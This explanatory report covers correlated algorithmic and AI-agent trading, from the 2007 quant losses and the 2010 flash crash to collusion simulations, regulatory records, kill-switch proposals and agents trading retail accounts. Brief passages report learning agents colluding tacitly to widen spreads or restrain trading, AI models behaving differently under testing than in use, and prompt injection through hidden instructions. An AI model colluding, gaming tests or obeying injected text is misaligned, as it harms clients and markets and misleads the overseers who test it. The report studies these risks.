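Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated portfolios based on five well-known measures, three of value and two of momentum. The value portfolios lost money steadily through July 2007, which suggests that someone had already begun to sell. They used records of about 805 million trades in large and medium-sized American companies to date a short burst of selling to 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. A longer one began when the market opened on 6 August and lasted until 1 p.m.

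Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which buys shares that have just fallen relative to others and sells those that have risen. It made money before and after that week in August 2007 but lost money during it. They infer that from 8 August, firms that normally profited from absorbing imbalances between buyers and sellers took less risk or stopped, just when other funds most needed someone to trade with. On 10 August, prices largely reversed. Their earlier 2007 paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, points out that funds that had cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

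The simulated portfolios fit the explanation well, and analysts at investment banks reached similar conclusions at the time. But Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses speculative and tentative, because funds don't disclose their positions and all the evidence is indirect. Nobody outside the industry has shown which fund sold first.

If this explanation is right, the August losses came from both a common input and funds' reactions to each other's trades. The shared measures gave the funds similar holdings, which did no harm for years, until one fund's sales triggered sales by the others. A fund that monitored only its own exposure to each measure would have known that it depended on book value, but not how many competitors did too.

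### Programs that respond to each other's trades

A learning program can wrongly treat the effect of its own purchases as a signal to buy, as in the FMSB example of a program that follows short-term price rises. Several such programs can make the same error with each other's purchases, which is harder to detect because each firm can recognise only its own trades.

Suppose a program responds to any price rise by buying enough to add another 30% of that rise over the next minute. After an initial rise of 10 cents, its purchases add 3 cents, then 0.9 cents, and so on, for a total of a little over 4 cents. If three firms run such a program on the same share, each minute's rise is 90% of the one before, and the original 10-cent rise grows to a dollar. With four firms, each rise is 120% of the one before, so the price accelerates until a limit or another trader stops it, even though each firm could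 have tested its program alone and found it stable.

Programs can also disturb a market when they stop trading at the same time. In a hypothetical case study by FMSB, learning agents at two bond dealers react to the same event by widening or withdrawing their quotes at the same moment. Clients who want to sell then find no buyer near the last price, and even a modest order can cause a sharp, brief fall. Neither dealer has traded too much, so limits on order size and position would not help. The scenario resembles the withdrawal that Khandani and Lo infer for August 2007.

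### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of programs reacting to one another is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in a little over half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds an analysis of every account's trades in the futures market where the fall began.

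Prices were already volatile that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Linking sales to volume is usually sensible, since a busy market tends to have more buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders were among the first to buy the contracts. These firms usually hold positions for only seconds or minutes, so they soon tried to sell what they had bought, often to each other. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the CFTC and SEC.

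The selling algorithm counted these resales as ordinary volume because it could not distinguish a buyer who meant to keep a contract from one who would resell it within a second. It responded to the increase in volume by sending more sell orders, according to CNN's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

In an invented example, other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. If its buyers keep what they buy, total volume settles at about 22,000 contracts a minute, of which the algorithm sells about 2,000. If traders pass each of its contracts on five more times within the minute, total volume settles at about 43,500 and the algorithm sells about 3,900, almost twice as many, although no new investor has arrived. If each contract changed hands more than 11 times, total volume would keep growing,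 because 9% of the extra volume would exceed the sale that created it.

By 2:45, the real algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the E-mini began to recover when trading resumed.

The fall had meanwhile spread to shares. Some traders were buying cheap E-minis and selling the shares in the index, a standard way to profit from a gap between the two prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors who had left standing orders to sell if a price fell. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

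Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and changes in high-frequency traders' holdings was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. But these traders and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts during those four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The crash didn't require a malfunction, because each program could do roughly what its designers intended while a large seller responded to activity that its own sales had helped to create.

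People still argue over how much the selling algorithm contributed. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that Nanex, a market data company, claimed the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders would. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with spoofing in the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. If his orders misled other programs about how many sellers there were, they may have weakened the market before the fall.

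In the crash described above, the seller followed a slow rule based on volume, and the high-frequency traders followed fast rules based on prices and their own holdings. Ross and colleagues cite the crash as an example of algorithms with similar rules acting together, but that description fits only partly. The crash is better evidence that programs with quite different rules can reinforce each other, so a market with a variety of methods isn't automatically safe.

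### Learning to hold back

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market for goods. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action will bring in each situation. They couldn't communicate, but they learned to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which made undercutting unprofitable.

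Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this question in financial markets. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, they simulated speculators who had private information about an asset's value and used reinforcement learning to decide how much to trade. The speculators learned to trade less on their information than competing traders would, and all of them earned more as a result.

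Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at $50 is really worth $51, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 1 cent. Both pay the final price. If each buys the amount that is best for itself given what the other does, they buy about 33,300 shares each, the price rises to about $50.67 and each earns about $11,100. If they each buy only 25,000 shares, the price stops at $50.50 and each earns $12,500. Other investors then see a price further from the true value.

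This arrangement is fragile because a speculator who expects the other to buy 25,000 shares can earn about $14,100 by buying 37,500. Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified two ways in which programs can still hold back. In one, they learn to punish a rival for trading too much by trading aggressively themselves for a while. This works only if prices aren't too efficient and the speculators' information advantage isn't too large.

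The other way requires no threat, only a shared bias in how the programs learn, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". For example, a program might lose money on an early large trade through bad luck, lower its estimate of how profitable large trades are, and then seldom try them again. If several programs learn in the same flawed way, they all trade cautiously and profit from it. This can happen even in efficient markets, where punishment fails.

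*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports a similar result for dealers. In a simulation by Cont and Xiong, competing market makers that used deep reinforcement learning to set their quotes settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. For the currency dealer described earlier, this might mean a gap of $0.0003 instead of $0.0002. Clients would pay more on every trade, but there would be no sudden event to investigate.

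As with learned spoofing, a firm's limits would probably not catch either kind of behaviour, because a program that buys 25,000 shares instead of 33,300 breaches none of them and earns a good profit. FMSB argues that the risk of collusion is in principle the same as with two human traders or two highly automated firms, and the harm to clients is indeed the same. But people who agree to fix prices usually have to communicate, and investigators can look for their messages, while the programs in these experiments exchange none.

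It is uncertain whether such behaviour would survive outside a simulation. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the research, reports that some results with Q-learning don't hold up when researchers add noise, and financial prices are very noisy. The review also suggests that collusion may in some cases be harder for programs that learn better. But a later paper, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, describes experiments by Frick in which more modern methods reached prices above the competitive level after much less training than Q-learning needs. It also reports that the outcome depends on both the learning method and the market's design.

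Training time matters because a trading firm can't let a program lose money for years while it learns. If collusion took a million rounds of trading against the same rivals, real markets would probably change too much for it to develop. Faster learning reduces this problem, but real rivals also come and go, change their models and hide their orders. These experiments show that collusion without communication is possible, but they don't show how common it is.

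### A simulated run on a fund

Coordination can also harm the programs themselves. In research that the European Central Bank (ECB) presented in 2026, AI agents acted as investors in a mutual fund and had to decide whether to withdraw their money. The simulation does not include market trading, but as in a market, each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose ten investors have $10 each in a fund that holds $100 of bonds. If five of them withdraw, the fund must pay out $50 at once. A hurried sale brings in only 80 cents for each dollar of bonds, so the fund has to sell $62.50 worth. The five who stayed are left with $37.50 of bonds, or $7.50 each. No one loses money if everyone stays, but an investor who expects others to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw first.

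The researchers compared Q-learning agents with agents based on language models. The Q-learning agents coordinated closely, but when the fund's assets might default, they withdrew more than conditions justified, in a pattern resembling a bank run. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that the researchers linked part of this to agents avoiding risk after earlier bad outcomes. This is similar to the learning bias of Dou, Goldstein and Ji, but here the shared caution made the fund more fragile instead of making the agents richer.

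The language-model agents coordinated less. Even with identical instructions, they often formed different expectations, which reduced the danger of a run but made the group's behavior harder to predict.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of Ross and colleagues that language models act alike. A correlation of 0.48 leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, which removes much of the randomness in a model's responses. Their agents also received an estimate of the asset's true value, while the investors in the ECB simulation had to guess what others would do. Language models may well interpret information the same way but disagree about how other traders will respond to it. The type of task and the type of program both affect how closely AI agents move together, so a single figure for "AI correlation" would mean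 little.

### Why real markets may be more stable

Real traders differ more than the agents in most of these simulations. Some firms forecast the next second and others the next year, and they use different data, models and limits. Ross and colleagues point out that the agents in their simulated market behaved alike partly because they all started with the same cash and holdings. The agents therefore reached their limits at about the same time, whereas a bank, a pension fund and a small trading house would not.

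The formula for the floor can be extended to a market with a mix of models. Suppose five families of models have equal shares of the trading. If the correlation of 0.48 came entirely from traits unique to each family, the floor would fall from 0.010 to 0.002, because errors in one family would partly cancel those in another. If half the correlation came from inputs that all the families share, the floor would fall only to 0.006. Using different sources of information as well would help reduce the correlation that comes from shared inputs.

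Ross and colleagues are pessimistic about mixing models. In their panel, two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies, so buying from several providers might achieve little. The evidence is thin, however. Their list contains two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven has only three same-company pairs, and a real difference could easily go unnoticed with so few.

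Differences in how long traders can wait also help stabilise prices. Khandani and Lo found that in August 2007 the simulated market-making strategy earned more the longer it held its positions. A firm with patient investors and little debt could therefore profit by buying what others had to sell. Such firms have a reason to trade against a crowd, but in 2007 they didn't do so quickly enough to prevent several days of heavy losses.

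Fast programs can also correct prices quickly, as they did in the simulated market with accurate information and probably when RavenPack's false alarms were reversed within about two minutes. A 2020 SEC staff report concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. A market can therefore have smaller pricing errors on most days and still have an occasional large one, and a yearly average would mostly reflect the ordinary days.

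FMSB judges that AI models currently appear to pose limited risk to the whole market, because people supervise them and independent controls restrict them. It doesn't attribute past flash crashes to AI, and the events of 2007 and 2010 took place before anyone traded with language models. The experiments with AI agents are all simulations. They support concern about what could happen if such agents handled a large share of trading, but they aren't evidence that AI agents have already caused a crash.

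The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, since few firms let AI agents act with limited human involvement. Supervision within each firm also does little about a position that is dangerous only because other firms hold it too. A crash caused by AI agents might not be easy to recognise. FMSB warns that problems could take longer to detect and contain when models are less transparent. To establish the cause, investigators would need to know which programs sold, in what order, and what each had read beforehand.

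## What regulators can see and what they can stop

Regulators in Europe and the United States have records that can show who sold first in a crash. The European records often identify the program too, but both sets contain almost nothing about what data the program had read.

### Algorithm codes in European reports

An investment firm in the EU or the UK must report each trade to its regulator by the end of the next working day. The rules for these transaction reports, known as RTS 22, set out 65 fields. Most describe the trade, such as the share, price, quantity, time, venue, buyer and seller. Two can identify an algorithm. Field 57, "investment decision within firm", gives the person or algorithm that decided to trade, and field 59, "execution within firm", gives the person or algorithm that determined how to carry out the trade.

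The firm makes up an identifier for each algorithm. The identifier must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently. A regulator can therefore collect all the trades reported under "MOM-0417", but cannot tell from the identifier how the algorithm works. EU and UK law lets the regulator demand a description of a firm's algorithmic strategies and details of their limits and testing, but it has to ask each firm separately.

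Each field has room for only one person or algorithm. If a trader and an algorithm both took part in the execution, the firm reports whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. If a trader reads a model's forecast and then decides to buy, the firm enters the trader's identifier in field 57, and the model doesn't appear in the report.

These field numbers come from the version of the form that took effect in 2018, and the form is changing. The EU amended the underlying law in 2024, and in November 2025 the FCA proposed cutting the UK form to 52 fields.

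In the Acme example, a vendor's false score led a fund's model to order 100,000 shares through a broker. The broker's report names the fund as the buyer and gives the code of the broker's execution algorithm in field 59. The broker leaves field 57 empty because its client made the decision to buy. Investment fund managers often have no duty to report trades themselves, and in those cases no report contains a code for the model that generated the order.

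A bank that bought Acme shares with its own money would fill in field 57. But the regulator would still get a single code covering every step from the article to the position, even if those steps included a language model, a forecast model and an optimiser. The vendor wouldn't appear in either case.

The broker's algorithm also displayed large sell orders and cancelled them. These orders never traded, so they are not in the transaction reports. A trading venue must keep records of all orders, including cancelled ones, for five years and give them to the regulator on request. These records include the algorithm codes, so a regulator who suspected spoofing could find all the sell orders the algorithm had cancelled on that venue.

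### The American audit trail

American investigators needed almost five months to publish their findings on the crash of May 2010, partly because they had to combine records from many sources. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in US shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report each order when they receive it, pass it on or change it, and when it trades or is cancelled. A regulator can follow a fund's order from its broker to an exchange, and see the broker's cancelled sell orders, without asking each exchange for its records.

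The database has no general equivalent of the European algorithm codes. It also leaves out futures, although the 2010 crash began in the futures market.

| Step in the Acme trade | EU and UK records | US audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Article and vendor's score | Absent | Absent |
| Fund's forecast model | Absent, or part of one code if the firm trades for itself | Absent |
| Fund that placed the order | Identified | Identified by a customer code |
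| Broker's execution algorithm | Code in field 59 | No algorithm code |
| Cancelled sell orders | In the venue's records | Recorded |
| Completed purchases | Recorded | Recorded |

Clock accuracy limits how well these records can establish who traded first. American brokers may let their clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. If two brokers report orders less than 100 milliseconds apart, the order with the later timestamp may have come first. European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 0.1 milliseconds of official time.

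### Searching for a shared signal

Suppose 40 funds buy Acme within two seconds of the false score. A supervisor with all the records could find the purchases and name the funds, but several explanations would fit. The funds might all subscribe to the same vendor, or to different vendors whose software made the same mistake. Some might have reacted only to the rise in price. If five funds bought in the first tenth of a second and the other 35 bought after the price had moved, many of the 35 were probably following the price.

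Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared successes that funds use the same vendor, because many good programs would buy on good news. A supervisor who obtained the vendor's archive could tell subscribers from other funds without seeing their code, by listing every false score from the past year and checking which funds had traded on them. If there were 200 false scores, a fund that doesn't use the vendor might happen to buy the named share within five seconds after two of them, while a subscriber might do so after 60.

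This method needs a vendor's data, which the supervisor may have no power to demand. It also works badly for a fund that combines the vendor's score with 200 other signals, since the score would change each order only slightly. If 100 such funds used the same vendor, the combined effect might matter even though the supervisor could not detect it in any one fund's orders.

The records are more useful for identifying who started a wave of selling. Khandani and Lo had to infer the order of events in August 2007 from prices and simulated portfolios. If a similar episode happened in American shares today, the SEC could look up the accounts that sold first and question the people who ran them.

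National Law Review's *Agentic AI* reports that the FCA is building a "market first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions. FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said the agent would draw on the regulator's data sets, which receive a billion rows a day, to tackle market abuse faster. The agent could help find the 40 purchases of Acme or the cancelled sell orders, but it can't identify a vendor that nobody reported.

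### Halts that respond to prices

Exchanges and regulators can stop trading without knowing what caused a price move. Price bands normally prevent shares in large American companies from trading more than 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes.

The bands move with the price, so a sudden jump is more likely to trigger a pause than a steady climb of the same size. If Acme's price rises by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier, about 2.5% lower. That gap stays within the band, so Acme could rise by about 10% in ten minutes without a pause.

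The United States also has market-wide circuit breakers, which are based on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The swing during the false tariff report of April 2025 could not trigger a halt, because the index was down by less than 7% beforehand and these breakers apply only to falls. European venues must be able to halt trading after a large price move, but they set their own thresholds, and the EU has no single breaker for the whole market.

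Exchanges trigger halts based on prices because they can calculate them instantly, while the cause of a move may be unclear for months. Halts can also work when nobody knows the cause, as the five-second pause in E-mini futures did in May 2010. A pause gives people time to check whether a headline is true and buyers time to arrive.

But if the cause remains when trading resumes, the same programs may continue as before. A vendor's false score for Acme would still be +0.5 after five minutes unless someone had corrected it. Traders may also rush to sell before an expected halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall in an index and closed the market after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in the first four days of trading, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended it.

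### A kill switch for the whole market

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference that the Bank's research could examine whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden listed this as one of several questions to study and did not propose a rule, though Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* made the idea sound further advanced.

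A firm's own kill switch stops programs that its staff can identify. To use a market-wide switch for AI, regulators would have to identify AI programs at every firm, which would be difficult with present records. European algorithm codes don't distinguish a neural network from a fixed rule. Even if they did, a switch that stopped only programs labelled as AI would miss an ordinary pricing program that trades on scores from a language model, which the dealer in the FMSB case study could have. Extending the switch to every program whose inputs depend on AI might stop most of the market.

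Regulators could instead stop all automated trading in the affected shares. This would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop programs that were correcting the error. After the false alarm about NetSuite, for example, a halt in the first few seconds would have left the wrong price in place for longer.

Breeden's speech leaves open who would trigger the switch. A venue could do it automatically after a set price move, but that would add little to existing circuit breakers. A regulator could look at the cause first, and EU and UK regulators can already order venues to suspend trading in a particular share. But officials who needed ten minutes to diagnose a fault would have been too late for most of the swing in April 2025. Regulators would also have to coordinate with regulators abroad, since many large companies' shares trade in more than one country.

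The company that supplies the faulty model could switch it off faster than anyone else, because many trading firms may use it over the internet. But doing so would create a danger like that of withdrawing the news score in the four-program fund. If a hundred firms lost the model at once, and all had set their programs to close positions when this happened, the shutdown could cause a crash.

### Hedges left half finished

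Stopping trading also leaves firms with the positions they had at that moment, including unfinished hedges. A hedge is a position that offsets the risk of another. Suppose a bank buys $20 million of shares from clients and starts selling index futures to protect itself against a fall in the market. A switch stops its programs after they sell $8 million of futures, leaving $12 million of shares unprotected. If prices are 5% lower when trading resumes, the bank loses about $600,000 on the unprotected shares.

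The same problem can occur with ordinary halts. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 American shares and exchange-traded funds, according to SEC staff. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Dealers normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, which is hard to do when some of the shares in the basket have stopped trading. The prices of many of these funds fell well below the value of their holdings that day.

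A market-wide switch could exempt orders that reduce a firm's risk, but whoever applied the exemption would need to know each firm's positions across all its markets in real time. For example, a sale of futures reduces the risk of a bank that owns shares and increases the risk of a bank that doesn't, and the futures exchange sees only the sale. Firms could certify their own orders, but a faulty program might wrongly certify orders that increase risk.

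Regulators could reduce the problem by slowing trading instead of stopping it. For example, they could cut every program's maximum order size by 90% so that the bank could finish its hedge gradually. Breeden's wording would allow this because it covers limiting trading as well as stopping it.

### Simulating the danger first

The Bank is investigating what makes AI agents trade alike before it decides whether to restrict them. Breeden described Project Logos, a joint project with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. Researchers place agents built on language models in a simulated financial market to find out which parts of an agent's design cause herding, where traders copy one another or react alike.

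Such an experiment could change one part of the design at a time. If ten agents sell after the same headline, the researchers could give half of them a different model, then different instructions, then different data, and measure which change reduces the selling most. A regulator would need to know this before choosing a remedy, because requiring firms to buy models from different suppliers would do little to reduce herding caused by a shared news feed.

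The work could also explore whether the agents' objectives should include public policy goals. For instance, a designer could add a penalty to a portfolio optimiser for selling while prices are falling fast, so that the agent sells less in a crash. But a firm that did this alone would keep its shares while competitors sold, and might lose more than they did. Firms would therefore have little reason to add the penalty unless a regulator required all of them to.

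Breeden also mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real use. If trading agents did the same, a reassuring simulation would be weaker evidence about a real market. A simulation in which the agents herd would still be useful, since it would show at least one way herding could arise.

### The dispute over waiting

These plans followed criticism from the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which in January 2026 accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she did not believe the financial sector was prepared for a major AI-related incident. The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year.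 Designation would let the financial regulators oversee the services these companies provide.

The Bank rejected the accusation in April. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) listed years of work, including surveys, discussions with firms, a public-private AI group and the simulations of herding. Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable, and said the Bank was analysing a range of AI scenarios and would make sure its broader stress tests covered them. Separately, it was working to include AI in cyber and operational tests.

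The committee's phrase understates the Bank's research but describes the rules fairly well. Almost everything in the letter that is relevant to trading is monitoring, analysis or guidance. The Bank doesn't commit to a test in which trading firms have to show how their models would respond to a false headline. It argued that advanced AI was not yet in use in a way that threatened the whole system, but accepted that the risk could grow quickly. That is a reason to prepare the test before the models are in wide use.

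Designating suppliers as critical third parties would help mainly with outages. The regime covers risks to the financial system from a failure or disruption in a supplier's services. It would clearly be relevant if a major AI company went offline and hundreds of trading programs lost their forecasts. It fits less well when a news vendor's feed runs without interruption but sometimes names the wrong company. By December 2025, more than a year after the regulators published the detailed rules, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

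The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, returned to the subject in November 2026. It still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But it wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence. It also warned that agents responding to similar information could cause harm even if each one did what its owner intended. That harm would include faster movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react.

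The FPC said firms will need to establish which system initiated a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. European transaction reports already identify the buyer and sometimes include a code for the algorithm, but they don't record what the algorithm's owner had authorised it to do.

### Warnings from Hall and Barr

FPC member Jonathan Hall, whose 2024 speech dealt with neural networks in trading, also warned that month that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Circuit breakers can interrupt a sudden fall, but two dealers whose programs learn to quote slightly wider spreads would never trigger one. A regulator would have a better chance of finding such dealers by comparing their quotes with those of dealers in similar markets.

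On 16 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a speech titled *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, his fourth entirely about AI in a year. Barr (2026) shared several of the British concerns. A Reuters story carried by CNA reports that he warned that trading models could herd and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. He also said that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an AI agent to act on an account.

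Three days earlier, the Federal Reserve had published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure is little evidence of concern about trading programs, because the worries CNA lists are cyberattacks, complex borrowing to pay for AI, and a broad fall in share prices if AI companies' earnings disappoint. Barr added the concerns about trading himself.

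Hall and Barr have access to confidential information from firms, so their concern deserves some weight. But their job is also to worry early, and the FPC's own assessment that use remains limited is consistent with the adoption surveys.

### Testing models side by side

The AFM has proposed testing models for synchronised behaviour, which would address a gap in the current rules. RTS 6 requires a firm to check that its own algorithm doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, but the firm can't test how its algorithm would act together with competitors' programs. A supervisor could send the same invented events to several firms and collect the orders their models would place.

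One possible measure divides the net amount the firms want to trade by the total amount:

S = |Σqᵢ| / Σ|qᵢ|

Here qᵢ is firm i's order in shares, with sales counted as negative. S is 1 if all the firms trade in the same direction and 0 if their purchases and sales cancel out. If eight firms each want to buy 100,000 shares and two each want to sell 100,000, S is 600,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.6. If ten firms each chose a direction by tossing a coin, S would average about 0.25 and would reach 0.6 or more about one time in nine, so a supervisor would need many test events before drawing a conclusion.

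Agreement isn't always a fault, so the supervisor could compare how firms respond to a true announcement and to a planted rumour, or to one report and to ten copies of it. Firms that all sell on the rumour share a weakness. The supervisor should also compare the net order with the share's normal volume, because ten tiny orders can produce an S of 1 and barely move the price.

Asking firms what orders their programs would place in response to an invented article would reveal much less of their methods than handing over their code. It would also show the combined effect of shared vendors, models and training data without requiring anyone to separate them. But a firm that buys finished scores couldn't run the test properly unless its vendor scored the article. A single round would also miss how programs respond to each other's trades. To include those responses, the supervisor could add up the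 orders, estimate the new price and send it back to the firms for a second round. The Bank has used this approach in stress simulations, in which financial firms learned of one another's actions and responded over several rounds.

Test results would go out of date as models changed. A yearly test would probably be enough for a fixed model, but a supervisor would learn little from it about a model that updates every day. Firms could also prepare their models for the test if they could predict the events in it.

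### AI agents in private accounts

Institutions have been cautious about letting AI agents trade, but in May 2026 Robinhood, an American broker for private investors, opened its platform to agents. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that customers can connect another company's agent to their accounts and have it buy and sell shares. According to The Information, Robinhood soon let agents trade options too, and later announced plans to add cryptocurrency.

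On 23 June, seven House Democrats, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent 13 questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. Foster and Sherman (2026) were concerned about brokers' disclaimers. They wrote that brokers offering such services had told customers they did not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and that the agents might make errors or behave unexpectedly.

In the letter, the lawmakers ask whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties, and when an agent or its developer would have to register with the SEC. They also ask whether the SEC has assessed the danger of agents acting on false rumours or on instructions hidden in text they read (prompt injection), and whether agents trained on similar data could herd. Finally, they ask whether the SEC has required safeguards such as position limits, approval of trades and transaction logs, and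 whether it needs new powers from Congress.

An American company that gives investment advice for pay usually has to register as an adviser and act in its clients' interests. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether an autonomous agent gives "investment advice" in the legal sense. If it does, the adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. LexBlog expects that the SEC may decide these questions case by case through enforcement, which could mean years of litigation.

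The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. The personal blog elmerdata.ai reported finding no public reply as of 13 August, but said the SEC had commented on agentic finance in other contexts. The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The SEC had withdrawn that proposal in June 2025, so it seems unlikely to revisit it soon.

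These agents would be hard to find in the audit trail. If 50,000 customers used the same model and it generated an order to sell the same stock for each of them, the audit trail would record orders from 50,000 individual accounts, with no field for the model. Robinhood could easily mark the orders that arrive through its connection for agents. It might not always know which model a customer's agent uses, but even a mark that didn't identify the model would let the SEC measure how often agents trade together.

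### What more reporting would cost

Regulators could ask firms to report their data sources as well as their trades. Each firm would list the main data sources and outside models behind each algorithm code in a register, and update the list when it changed. This would be simpler than adding a list of sources to every trade, because a model may use 200 sources and send thousands of orders a day. With 40 firms, 20 algorithms each and 200 inputs per algorithm, the register would have 160,000 entries, far fewer than the FCA's billion rows a day.

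The supervisor could then look up every algorithm that read the Acme score and find its trades through the European codes. The main expense would be keeping the register correct, since each firm would have to trace indirect inputs as well as direct ones. The register would also need to cover fund managers whose models don't currently appear in any report. The United States would need algorithm codes before it could use a register in the same way. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a large US database, has cost well over $100 million a year to run, and the industry has fought over who should pay.

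Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to handing over source code than to naming data vendors. In 2015 the CFTC proposed letting officials inspect futures traders' source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that a leak could destroy the value of their work, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020. The names of a fund's data vendors reveal much less than its code or the weights on its signals. They still have some value to a competitor, particularly if the fund has found an unusual source, so the regulator could ask only about vendors and models that many firms use, which are also the ones most likely to cause correlated trading.

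Many in the industry argue that the existing rules are enough. In her April letter, Breeden cited a 2022 consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe and responsible adoption of AI, and later discussions in which firms supported the PRA's approach. These responses are good evidence that firms can work with the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules can contain a problem shared by many firms, because respondents know their own systems and not their competitors'. The firms would also bear most of the cost of new reporting. By June, Breeden was saying that regulators must keep asking whether rules that treat all technologies alike are still enough.

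Rathi told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the FCA wasn't yet asking for new powers over AI, Legal 500 reports. But the FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. This takes less work than a register because firms report only when something goes wrong. The reports can also explain causes that don't appear in trading data.

But a firm can report only what it notices. If the false Acme score cost each of 40 funds $100,000, each might treat it as an ordinary trading loss, too small to report. Together they would have lost $4 million to one vendor's mistake. With a register, a supervisor who received a single report could look up which other funds to contact. Incident reporting alone would expose the wider problem only if several funds had traced their losses to the vendor.
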